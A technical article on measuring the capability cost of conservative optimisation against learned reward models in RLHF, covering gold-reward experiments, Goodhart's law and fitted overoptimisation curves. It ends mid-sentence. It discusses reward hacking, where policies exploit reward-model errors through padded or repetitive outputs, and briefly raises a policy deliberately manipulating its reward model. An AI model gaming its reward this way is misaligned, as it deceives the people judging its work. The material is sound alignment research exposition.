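# Measuring the capability cost of conservative optimisation against learned rewards

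## Learned rewards and the ways to optimise them cautiously

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, mainly language models, on people's judgements of their outputs. Developers use it when they cannot write down what makes an output good but people can recognise a good one, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. They collect judgements, train a second network to predict them, and then adjust the original system so that its outputs score well with the second network. Because the predictions are imperfect, if developers push the score too far, the outputs score highly but people like them less than before. Developers therefore limit the optimisation. This restraint is conservative optimisation, and its capability cost is the real improvement that developers give up.

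### From comparisons to a reward model

The judgements are usually comparisons between two outputs. In *Lecture 2* of his course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One response attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, which affects short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other says little more than that light interacts with the atmosphere. An annotator marks the better response, and the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response form one training example. Comparing outputs is often easier and more reliable for people than grading them on a scale, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning.

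A reward model is a network trained on human or synthetic comparisons to score outputs. As Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, explains, developers commonly build one by adding a small layer to a language model, which turns the model's final internal state into a single number. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers with the choice an annotator made. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

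P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose the Rayleigh answer scores 2.0 and the vague one 0.6. The difference is 1.4, so the formula gives a probability of about 0.80 that an annotator picks the Rayleigh answer. Equal scores would give 0.50, and a difference of 2.8 would give 0.94.

Training adjusts the network's weights to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, which for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the annotator's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.22 if the annotator chose the Rayleigh answer and 1.62 if the annotator chose the vague one. The less probable choice also changes the scores more, since the gradient with respect to the score difference is about four times as large. The procedure amounts to logistic regression on differences between scores.

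Only the difference between two scores carries information, because adding 10 to both leaves every probability unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore recommends judging a reward model by how often it ranks unseen pairs correctly, how well its probabilities match the frequency of actual choices, and how a system behaves after training on it.

Annotators also disagree with one another and make mistakes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) represents this by dividing the difference in true reward by a noise scale before applying the formula. With a noise scale of 2 and a true difference of 1.4, annotators pick the better answer only 67% of the time. A reward model trained on a limited number of such labels will get some of the underlying preference wrong.

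### Proxy reward and gold reward

The proxy reward is the reward model score that the developer optimises. The gold reward is the score that researchers treat as the truth in an experiment. They use it to judge results but do not optimise it directly.

Nobody can ordinarily observe a gold reward, because there is no numerical record of what people would prefer across all possible outputs, and asking annotators about every output would be slow and expensive. Experimenters therefore often use a substitute. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human annotators and trained smaller reward models on its preference labels. The large model's score was the gold reward, and the smaller models' scores were the proxies.

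A gold reward of this kind is true only because the experimenters define it that way. Gao and colleagues point out that annotators sometimes choose an output that merely appears to match their intent, and they cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. An experiment that treats the annotators' choices as the truth cannot detect such errors.

### Two ways to optimise the score

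In this field, a policy is a system viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reference policy is the model before optimisation, and researchers measure how far the optimised policy has moved from it. The reference policy has usually already learned to follow instructions from written demonstrations.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that responses with high scores become more likely. The most familiar algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restrains how much the policy changes in each update. Each round starts from the policy that the previous round produced, so many small changes can add up to a large difference from the reference policy.

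Best-of-n does not change the model's weights. The developer draws n outputs from the reference policy for the same prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. A larger n makes the search stronger, and the computation must be repeated for every prompt. The reference policy could have produced any output that best-of-n returns, though perhaps very rarely.

In mathematics and programming, a program can often check whether an answer is correct, so some reinforcement learning uses no reward model. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, considers such verifiable rewards much less prone to overoptimisation than learned ones, and reports that many training recipes for reasoning models and software agents now omit the penalty on distance from the reference policy. The case for cautious optimisation is stronger when the reward is a model's prediction.

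### Measuring distance from the reference policy

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the optimised model's output distribution has moved from the reference policy. For each possible output, it takes the natural logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the new probabilities. The result is in nats, the unit of information used with natural logarithms.

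Consider a policy with only two possible outputs, each with probability 0.5. Optimisation moves it to 0.8 and 0.2. The KL divergence is

0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 = 0.193 nats.

If the policy had moved half as far, to 0.65 and 0.35, the divergence would be 0.046 nats, about a quarter as much. For modest changes, the divergence grows with the square of the shift, so Gao and colleagues plot their results against the square root of the divergence. This distance, d, is 0.44 for the full move and 0.21 for the half move.

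The divergence depends on the order of the two policies. Averaging with the reference policy's probabilities instead of the new policy's would give 0.223 nats for the same pair. The usual order penalises the new policy for favouring outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, and the divergence is infinite if the new policy can produce an output that the reference policy never produces.

A language model has too many possible outputs to sum over, so practitioners estimate the KL divergence from samples. They draw responses from the optimised model, add up the log-probabilities of each response's tokens (the word fragments that make up the text) under both the optimised and reference models, and average the difference. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n if ties between scores are negligible. This gives 0.193 nats for best-of-2, about the same as the toy policy's move,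 and 1.84 for best-of-16.

KL divergence measures how much a policy has changed, not whether the change was an improvement. Moving the toy policy to 0.2 and 0.8 also gives a divergence of 0.193 nats, even if that makes the worse output the more likely one.

### Why the score stops being a good guide

Early in optimisation, the model's outputs resemble those that annotators compared, and a higher score usually goes with a better output. Raising the score removes ordinary faults such as vagueness or a missed instruction. Later, fewer of these faults remain, and higher scores come increasingly from mistakes in the reward model. Lambert's *Over Optimization* mentions verbose, confident answers that are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare tokens that happen to raise the score. The gold reward can then peak and decline while the proxy reward continues to rise. Optimising past that peak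 is called overoptimisation.

Overoptimisation differs from overfitting, in which a model scores well on its training examples but badly on new ones on the same measure. An overoptimised model can score well on new prompts and still give bad answers, because the learned reward used to score them is flawed.

When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. This general phenomenon is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms behind it. Two of them, regressional and extremal, describe the main errors of a reward model. The causal variety arises when someone intervenes on a measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, and the adversarial variety arises when another agent works against the person who set the measure.

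#### Noise that selection picks up

Regressional Goodhart occurs because a high score is partly merit and partly luck. Let the proxy reward equal the gold reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed around zero. Anyone who selects outputs for a high proxy reward then also selects for favourable noise. The expected gold reward is the proxy reward multiplied by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

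With a gold variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.5, the factor is two thirds. Best-of-4 then reaches an average proxy reward of 1.26 and an average gold reward of 0.84, while best-of-16 reaches 2.16 and 1.44. The gap between the two rewards grows from 0.42 to 0.72, but the gold reward still rises. Gao and colleagues conclude that noise of this kind can never make the gold reward fall as the proxy reward rises. A developer who stops early in such a setting therefore loses part of the gain without avoiding any harm.

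*Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, treats this as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to overcome, since Bayes' rule shows how much to discount a high score. The discount corrects the developer's expectations but does not change which output ranks highest when the noise is equally large for every output.

The reassuring result depends on the noise being normal, or at least tightly bounded. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error with other distributions. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, very large errors are more common than very large goal values, and the proxy and goal become negatively correlated among the highest scores. Selecting for high proxy scores then does harm, even though the error is purely random.

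#### Errors on outputs unlike the training data

Extremal Goodhart arises when optimisation produces outputs for which the learned relation no longer holds. Gao and colleagues illustrate this with answer length. Suppose annotators compared answers of 50 to 300 words and usually preferred the longer one. A reward model trained on their choices may score longer answers higher without limit, since none of the comparisons included an answer of 2,000 words. Reinforcement learning can then lengthen answers well past the point at which readers benefit. More comparisons in the 50 to 300 word range would reduce the noise there but could leave the error at 2,000 words unchanged.

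Manheim and Garrabrant describe two routes to this failure. The learned relation may leave out terms that are small where the data lie but large elsewhere. Or the relation itself may change beyond some boundary, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal error to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and considers extremal error harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation gets stronger. Gao and colleagues expect extremal error to be the main reason gold reward declines.

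### Three kinds of caution

One cautious approach is to keep the optimised policy close to the reference policy, either by subtracting a multiple of their KL divergence from the proxy reward or by capping the divergence at a set number of nats. The outputs then stay closer to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

Stopping early means ending reinforcement learning after fewer steps, or drawing fewer candidates in best-of-n, while the proxy reward could still rise. The safety margin is the distance a developer deliberately leaves between the stopping point and the estimated peak.

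Pessimism means lowering the proxy reward of outputs whose score is uncertain. One common method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and lower an output's reward when their scores disagree.

Each of these methods protects against overoptimisation but may also forgo real gains. A long answer may be unlike anything in the training data and still be the best one available. A penalty on distance discourages it along with the padded answers, and an ensemble may score it low because its members were not trained on anything like it. Aouad and colleagues describe the same dilemma for the KL budget, where too small a budget leaves improvement unused and too large a one risks overoptimisation. Which danger is greater depends on the reward model's errors. If the only errors are thin-tailed noise, any restraint lowers the gold reward, whereas large errors on unfamiliar outputs can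 make a moderate limit better than none. A developer who cannot observe the gold reward does not know which situation applies or where the gold reward peaks. The capability cost of caution is the difference in gold reward between that peak and the cautious setting.

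## Gold-reward experiments and the curve they produce

Finding where gold reward peaks requires measuring it at many points during optimisation, and neighbouring points differ only slightly. Human annotators would have to provide a very large number of labels, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used a large reward model instead. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) later applied the method to training without a separate reward model. The two papers established the gold-reward curve as a measure of overoptimisation.

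### The synthetic experiment

Gao and colleagues trained a GPT-3-family language model with 1.2 billion parameters on human-written demonstrations to produce the reference policy. This policy wrote pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the gold model scored both. The gold model is a reward model with 6 billion parameters that OpenAI had trained for InstructGPT, its instruction-following version of GPT-3. The answer with the higher gold score became the preferred one, so these labels have none of the inconsistency of human labels. The researchers made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back a tenth for testing.

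They then trained proxy reward models on the other 90,000 comparisons. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, all fewer than the gold model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the difference in size. Human preferences are probably too complex for any reward model to represent exactly, and a small network imitating a large one has a similar limitation.

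In the last stage, the researchers optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the outputs with the gold model at successive points. To make runs comparable, they shifted all scores so that the reference policy averages zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the reference policy's average.

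One prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates and a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-n returned "A sponge", which had a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. With 100 candidates, it returned an answer about a tornado, and the proxy reward rose to 0.90 while the gold reward fell to −0.34. With 30,000, it returned an answer about a pothole, with a gold reward of 0.55. Results for a single prompt vary erratically, and a smooth curve appears only in the average over many prompts.

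### The distance that best-of-n covers

The KL divergence of best-of-n from the reference policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which depends only on n. An output's rank u is the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that have a lower proxy reward. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below a given u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so its probability density is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times that of a single draw. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio under best-of-n, or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

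The last column of the table shows the average gold reward that best-of-n would reach if gold rewards were normally distributed and the proxy ranked every output correctly.

| n | KL (nats) | Distance d | Gold reward with a perfect proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 3.24 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 4.27 |

With a perfect proxy, gold reward rises by about 1.3 standard deviations per unit of d throughout the table. The plot is almost a straight line, so a marked bend points to errors in the proxy. This is a good reason to use the square root of the divergence as the horizontal axis. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model with normally distributed gold rewards, no policy can gain more than √2 (about 1.41) standard deviations per unit of d, however good its information.

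The formula holds for any proxy without ties, even one that gives each output a random score. With such a proxy, best-of-1,000 still reaches a KL divergence of 5.91 nats from the initial policy but does not improve the gold reward.

### The two fitted curves

Gao and colleagues found that one simple formula describes the gold reward under best-of-n and another describes it under reinforcement learning. For best-of-n,

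R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning,

R = d(α − β ln d).

R is the gold reward, and the researchers fit α and β to each proxy's results. In the best-of-n formula, α is the slope at the start, where gold reward rises fastest with distance. β determines how quickly that rise slows and turns into a fall. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, gold reward is 0.8 at a distance of 1 and peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5. It then falls back to 0.8 at 4 and to 0 at 5.

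The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, so Gao and colleagues do not expect it to hold very close to the reference policy. In this formula, α is the gold reward at a distance of 1, since ln 1 is zero. Under best-of-n, the gain in gold reward falls back to zero at twice the distance of the peak, whereas under reinforcement learning it does so at about 2.7 times that distance. Because β multiplies a different quantity in each formula, comparing its values across the two does not show which method overoptimises more.

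The paper interprets both coefficients using Goodhart's law. Proxy reward grows roughly linearly with d, so the amount by which its slope exceeds α can be interpreted as regressional error, the part of a high score that is due to luck. β would then mostly reflect extremal error, which arises on outputs unlike the training data. This interpretation fits the shape of the curves, but the experiment did not separate the two kinds of error.

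Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted their new results up to n = 60,000 well. This test did not extend very far in the formula's units, because using sixty times as many samples increased the distance only from 2.43 to 3.16. The evidence for the reinforcement learning formula is weaker. They fitted it to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but they had seen complete runs before choosing it. They also tried replacing ln d with ln(1 + d), which gives a finite slope at zero, but this version extrapolated considerably worse.

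They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. Its curve looks nearly straight when plotted against d, but a straight line fits it poorly, and their fits underestimated the proxy reward at large distances.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

Optimising against larger proxies produced higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation. With the policy and the data held fixed, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, and roughly logarithmically, with the proxy's parameter count. Under reinforcement learning, the same α fit every proxy size, and only β fell as proxies grew. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold reward for a proxy from its size. Training proxies on more comparisons also helped, though the coefficients changed less regularly.

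In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a larger policy did not exploit a proxy's faults sooner, although they had expected it to. They optimised policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. A repeat with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. Two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern might not hold if a policy became capable enough to manipulate its reward model deliberately.

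The reinforcement learning formula also implies that developers could reach a higher gold reward by collecting fresh labels and retraining the reward model as they go. Suppose they cover the distance d in k equal stages, with a new proxy for each stage and the same α and β throughout. If the distances add up, the final gold reward is βd ln k higher than in a single run. With β = 0.3 and d = 5, four stages would add about 2.1 standard deviations. That figure depends on these assumptions, which the paper did not test, and the gain cannot keep growing with k because the formula fails at short distances. The gain comes entirely from the β term, and fresh reward models would not remove the regressional error that lowers α.

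### Why KL divergence cannot compare optimisers

Reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its KL divergence also gets much higher before the gold reward falls. In best-of-n, each doubling of n adds only about 0.69 nats once n is large. In PPO, small updates accumulate, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

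In a replication with openly available models, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023, *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*) ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats, but plotted their PPO runs as far as 150 nats. Part of this difference in scale comes from how they calculated the divergence. They used the exact formula for best-of-n, but for PPO they averaged half the square of the log-probability ratio, an estimate that is accurate when the two policies are close together and can be far off when they are not. So even two reinforcement learning curves may have different horizontal axes if the researchers estimated the divergence differently.

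A more fundamental problem is that KL divergence counts changes unrelated to reward, such as a new greeting that affects neither model's score. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding few nats. Gao and colleagues therefore consider KL divergence suitable for measuring progress within one optimisation method but not for comparing methods. A limit of 10 nats would allow an enormous best-of-n search but might stop PPO long before its gold reward peaks.

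The two methods look more alike when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward. Reinforcement learning initially needs a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but its gold reward later peaks higher. In these experiments, an explicit KL penalty did not raise the gold reward reached at a given KL distance.

### The same shape without a reward model

Some methods train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a reference policy. The implicit reward is the logarithm of a response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. A coefficient controls how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues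 studied DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same quantities.

They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven settings of the coefficient. In place of gold reward, they used the win rate, which is the share of each model's summaries that GPT-4 preferred to the summaries in the dataset.

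For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference policy. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. Policies with loose limits on distance often performed best after training on only a quarter of the data and then got worse. Rafailov and colleagues found a similar pattern for DPO and SLiC in further runs with another model and another dataset.

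The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results therefore support the finding that win rate rises and then falls with distance, but they do not show that the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula is right.

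The decline occurs even though there is no separate proxy for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues attribute it to the comparisons leaving much of the policy undetermined. In their simplest example there are three possible responses, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons of the first two. Any policy that gives those two equal probability minimises the DPO loss, including one that always produces the third response, which appears in no comparison. Training can therefore shift probability towards untested outputs without increasing the loss. The usual training statistics were little help in detecting the decline, since for DPO and SLiC the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons had little or no correlation with the win rate.

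In this experiment, GPT-4 judged the summaries but did not label the training comparisons, so part of the decline could reflect disagreement between GPT-4 and the original annotators. The OpenAI setup rules this out because its gold model does both, so any decline must come from the proxy's failure to learn the gold reward. This experiment's win rate also cannot exceed 100%, so it flattens near the top even when quality is still improving.

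### Later replications

Coste and colleagues repeated the original experiment with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that other researchers had trained on human preferences. They report the same qualitative results. In another version, they reversed a quarter of the labels because human annotators typically agree with one another only 60–75% of the time. A single proxy trained on these noisy labels overoptimised under PPO unless a fairly strong penalty held the policy back. Such curves rarely extend further because best-of-n search takes so much computing. Generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took the team about 700 hours on an A100 GPU.

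In 2026 Aouad and colleagues repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, more than ten times the size of the original, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts. Their fitted relation describes how the height of the peak grows with the number of comparisons, and it held for labels with and without noise. It does not test the part of the original formula that describes the decline. Their second optimisation method reweighted a fixed pool of responses, and they left policy training and human preferences to future work.

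The hump has therefore appeared with several families of models, with clean and noisy labels, and with and without a separate reward model. The specific formulas have been tested less. The values of α and β are specific to one combination of proxy, policy and gold model, and we should not expect them to carry over to another.

### How well a gold model stands in for people

A synthetic gold reward cannot reveal mistakes in the human labels. The first author of the original paper, posting as leogao on the Alignment Forum, writes that the mismatch between labels and human intent "plausibly contains a majority of the difficulty of outer alignment", the problem of giving an AI system the right goal. The measured decline therefore includes only the harm from imitating the labels imperfectly.

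The proxy and the gold model can also share errors. If the gold model overrates confident answers, its labels train the proxy to do the same. Optimisation then produces more confident answers, and both scores rise even if people like the answers less. The peak appears later and higher than it would with human judges, so the measured capability loss from caution is too large. Gao and colleagues name correlation between reward models as a reason their results might not transfer to real settings, and all their models came from the GPT-3 family. Adding more judges may not solve the problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that extra judges add little information when their errors are correlated.

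The choice of proxy also affects how much overoptimisation occurs. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used three proxies that agreed with the same gold model on 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2% of 5,000 test pairs. The paper notes that a proxy very close to the gold model leaves little error for any cautious method to correct. An experiment with such a proxy would show hardly any benefit from caution, but this would be weak evidence about human preferences, which reward models predict much less reliably.

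Overall agreement is also an incomplete guide, because it matters which outputs the proxy misranks. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analyses proxies that rank most outputs correctly but reverse the order of the best ones. The win rate looks acceptable at small divergences and collapses at larger ones. The same number of mistakes among the worst outputs would matter much less, since a well-optimised policy seldom produces those. Two proxies with the same accuracy can therefore have very different peaks.

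In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) made the most direct comparison between synthetic judges and people. They trained models on about 10,000 human comparisons and, separately, on comparisons by language models standing in for the annotators. Their main simulator combined 13 simulated annotators and reversed a quarter of the training labels at random. With either the human labels or this simulator's labels, the win rate rose and then fell as the proxy reward increased. With a third set of labels, from a single GPT-4 prompt, the win rate did not fall within the range they tested.

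The GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of human annotators roughly two times in three, about as often as another human did, so by the usual standard it was a reasonable imitation. But its labels were much more consistent, scoring 0.1 on Dubois and colleagues' measure of variability, against 0.35 for people. They suggest that human inconsistency damages the reward model and so brings on overoptimisation sooner. Anyone who relied on the GPT-4 labels would have concluded that optimisation could safely go much further than it could with human labels. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Gao and colleagues observed a decline with perfectly consistent labels. However, many of their proxy reward models were tiny, while Dubois and colleagues built theirs from a 7-billion-parameter model, which may have learned clean labels well enough to move the peak beyond the range tested.

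The main simulator ranked methods very well. Across 11 systems, the ranking from training and judging with simulated feedback had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking from training and judging with human feedback. The correlation was 0.94 without the ready-made systems, for which only the judging differed. The simulator was less reliable for the sizes of gains. In simulated judging, PPO raised the win rate against an OpenAI model from 37% to 47%. In human judging, the best PPO model trained on simulated labels won 43% of the time, compared with 44% for the model before optimisation and 55% for PPO trained on human labels.

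Human ratings are also flawed. The crowdworkers in this study favoured longer answers, as did the simulated annotators, and best-of-16 raised the average output length from 278 to 570 characters. Dubois and colleagues also plotted human win rates against proxy reward instead of distance and fitted no curve to them, so their study confirms that gold reward declines with human judges but provides no α or β for them. These values matter because the cost of caution is a difference between two gold rewards, and a synthetic experiment can rank two cautious settings correctly but misstate how much real improvement separates them.

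## Calculating the cost of stopping short of the peak

The cost of caution is the gold reward at the peak minus the gold reward at the cautious setting, for the same proxy and optimiser. It is measured in the same units as the gold reward, usually standard deviations of the reference policy's scores. Dividing the cost by the peak gain, the rise in gold reward from the reference policy to the peak, gives the share of the available improvement that the developer forgoes.

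For example, the best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.2 peaks at a gold reward of 1.25 and a distance of 2.5, which takes about 1,400 candidates per prompt to reach. A developer who stops at a distance of 2, with about 147 candidates, gets a gold reward of 1.20. Stopping early gives up 0.05 of gold reward, or 4% of the peak gain, and uses about a tenth of the computing.

### Other baselines

The shortfall in the same setting looks far larger when measured against a perfect reward. With a perfect proxy and normally distributed gold rewards, best-of-1,400 would reach about 3.3. The cautious developer falls 2.1 short of that, but searching up to the peak would recover only 0.05. The rest is due to the proxy's errors, and only a better reward model would recover it.

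Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, use this baseline to judge reward models. They define a policy's regret as the gap between its gold reward and the best that any policy could reach within the same KL budget, divided by the gap between the best and worst gold rewards. Nobody can compute the best policy exactly, so they instead divide the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model directly with identical settings.

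The study trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each as the gold model for the other nine to obtain many proxy-gold pairs. A proxy's accuracy on a standard set of comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the ratio under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO. Proxies of similar accuracy could still give very different results. With one gold model, gold reward hardly declined, while with another it declined for nearly every proxy.

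The ratio is a reasonable test of a reward model but a poor guide to how far to optimise. In the worked example it falls from about 62% at a distance of 1 to 45% at a distance of 2 and 37% at the peak, because a perfect proxy would keep improving the outputs at a steady rate while the real one improves them more and more slowly. A developer who tried to maximise the ratio would hardly optimise at all, even though gold reward keeps rising up to a distance of 2.5.

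*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) plots one curve from optimising the gold reward directly and a lower one from optimising the proxy. The gap between the curves is the gold reward lost because the reward model is imperfect. The loss from stopping short of the peak is a difference between two points on the lower curve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) also separates these quantities. Its benchmark uses tasks with checkable answers and has each reward model choose among up to 32 responses. It reports the highest true score on the curve, the true score at 32, and the error relative to the best response available. The highest score minus the score at 32 is the loss from using all 32 responses when fewer would have been better.

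A developer without gold scores may use the highest proxy score as the baseline, which overstates the loss. Suppose the proxy reward in the worked example is on the same scale as the gold reward and rises by 1.2 per unit of distance. The proxy reward would be 3.8 with 60,000 candidates, at a distance of 3.16, and 2.4 at the cautious setting, so caution appears to reduce the reward by 1.4. But the gold reward with 60,000 candidates is 1.16, which is 0.04 lower than at the cautious setting.

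Khalaf and colleagues compare the discrepancy to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomised experiments with several treatments, separates this effect from regret. The winner's curse is the difference between the estimate for the chosen treatment and that treatment's true average. Regret is the true loss from the choice, so it depends on which treatment the experimenter chose, not on how high its estimate was. The cost of caution is likewise a difference between true values, so it excludes the inflation in the higher proxy score.

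Even harmless noise makes the proxy reward greatly overstate the loss from stopping early. In the earlier example of normally distributed noise, going from best-of-4 to best-of-16 raises the proxy reward by 0.90 and the gold reward by 0.60, so the proxy overstates the loss from stopping at four candidates by 50%.

### The gain kept at a fraction of the peak distance

The percentages below are calculated from the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to their gold-reward curves, not measured directly. Let d* be the distance at which gold reward peaks, R* the gold reward at that distance, and f the fraction of d* at which the developer stops.

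For best-of-n, R = d(α − βd). Its slope, α − 2βd, is zero at d* = α/(2β), where R* = α²/(4β). Substituting f·d* for d gives

R(f·d*) = f · α/(2β) · (α − fα/2) = R*(2f − f²).

For reinforcement learning, R = d(α − β ln d). The slope is α − β − β ln d, which is zero when ln d* = α/β − 1, so α − β ln d* equals β and R* = β·d*. Substituting again gives

R(f·d*) = f·d*(β − β ln f) = R* · f(1 − ln f).

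Both coefficients cancel, so the result depends only on f and the choice of optimiser. KL divergence is the square of the distance, so the fraction of the peak's KL divergence is f².

| Fraction of peak distance, f | KL divergence, relative to the peak | Gain kept, best-of-n | Gain kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% | 85% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 99% | 99% |
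| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 156% | 94% | 97% |
| 1.5 | 225% | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 400% | 0% | 61% |

Stopping a small margin short of the peak loses little of the gain. This does not depend much on the particular formulas, because any smooth curve is nearly flat around its highest point. Stopping 20% short of the peak distance loses 4% of the gain under best-of-n and 2% under reinforcement learning. Close to the peak, the loss grows with the square of the margin, so halving a small margin cuts the loss to about a quarter.

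The same margin can sound larger or smaller depending on how a developer expresses it. Half the peak distance is a quarter of the KL budget at the peak. If the peak is at 40 nats, a developer who stops at 10 has halved the distance and keeps 85% of the gain under reinforcement learning. In PPO without a KL penalty, distance grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, so this also means about half the training. The gap between measures is larger in best-of-n. In the worked example, half the peak distance takes 12 candidates instead of 1,400 and delivers three quarters of the gain.

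### Misjudging the peak by a factor of two

If a developer misjudges the distance to the peak by a factor of two, stopping short loses less of the gain than overshooting. Under best-of-n, stopping at half the distance loses 25% of the gain, while going to twice the distance loses all of it. Under reinforcement learning, the losses are 15% and 39%. The losses are smaller if the developer misjudges the peak's KL divergence, rather than its distance, by a factor of two. Best-of-n then loses 9% of the gain at half the peak's KL divergence and 17% at twice the peak's KL divergence, and reinforcement learning loses 5% and 8%.

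This asymmetry applies when the developer misses the peak by a given factor. If the developer is instead equally likely to stop a given distance too early or too late, the best-of-n formula leaves 75% of the gain at both 0.5 and 1.5 times the peak distance. Under the reinforcement learning formula, going too far is then slightly better, with 89% of the gain left at 1.5 times the peak distance and 85% at 0.5.

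There are good reasons to expect the estimated distance to the peak to be off by a multiplicative factor, particularly in reinforcement learning. The best-of-n peak is at α/(2β), so overestimating β by a factor of two halves the estimated distance. The reinforcement learning peak is at exp(α/β − 1), which is very sensitive to errors in the fit. If the true α/β is 3 and the fit gives 3.7, an error of less than a quarter, the estimated distance doubles from 7.4 to 14.9, and the corresponding KL divergence rises from 55 nats to about 220.

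The compute required limits how far best-of-n can overshoot the peak. When the peak is at a distance of 2.5, going twice that far would take about 200 billion candidates per prompt. With a poor proxy, the peak may be at a distance of 0.8, which takes only four candidates to reach, and 34 are enough to go twice as far. The danger of overshooting is therefore greatest with weak reward models.

The formulas are least reliable far from the peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably overstates the gain from very short runs, and neither accounts for the abrupt collapse that can follow when a proxy misranks the best outputs. A developer who suspects such a collapse has reason to leave a wider margin than one based on the table.

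### How the budget should grow with the data

A developer who collects more comparisons gets a better reward model and should be able to optimise further. Aouad and colleagues ask how much further. They represent possible responses as a large set whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A fraction p of these responses are candidate answers to any given prompt. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. Whatever reward model or selection rule the developer uses, the average gain in gold reward cannot exceed

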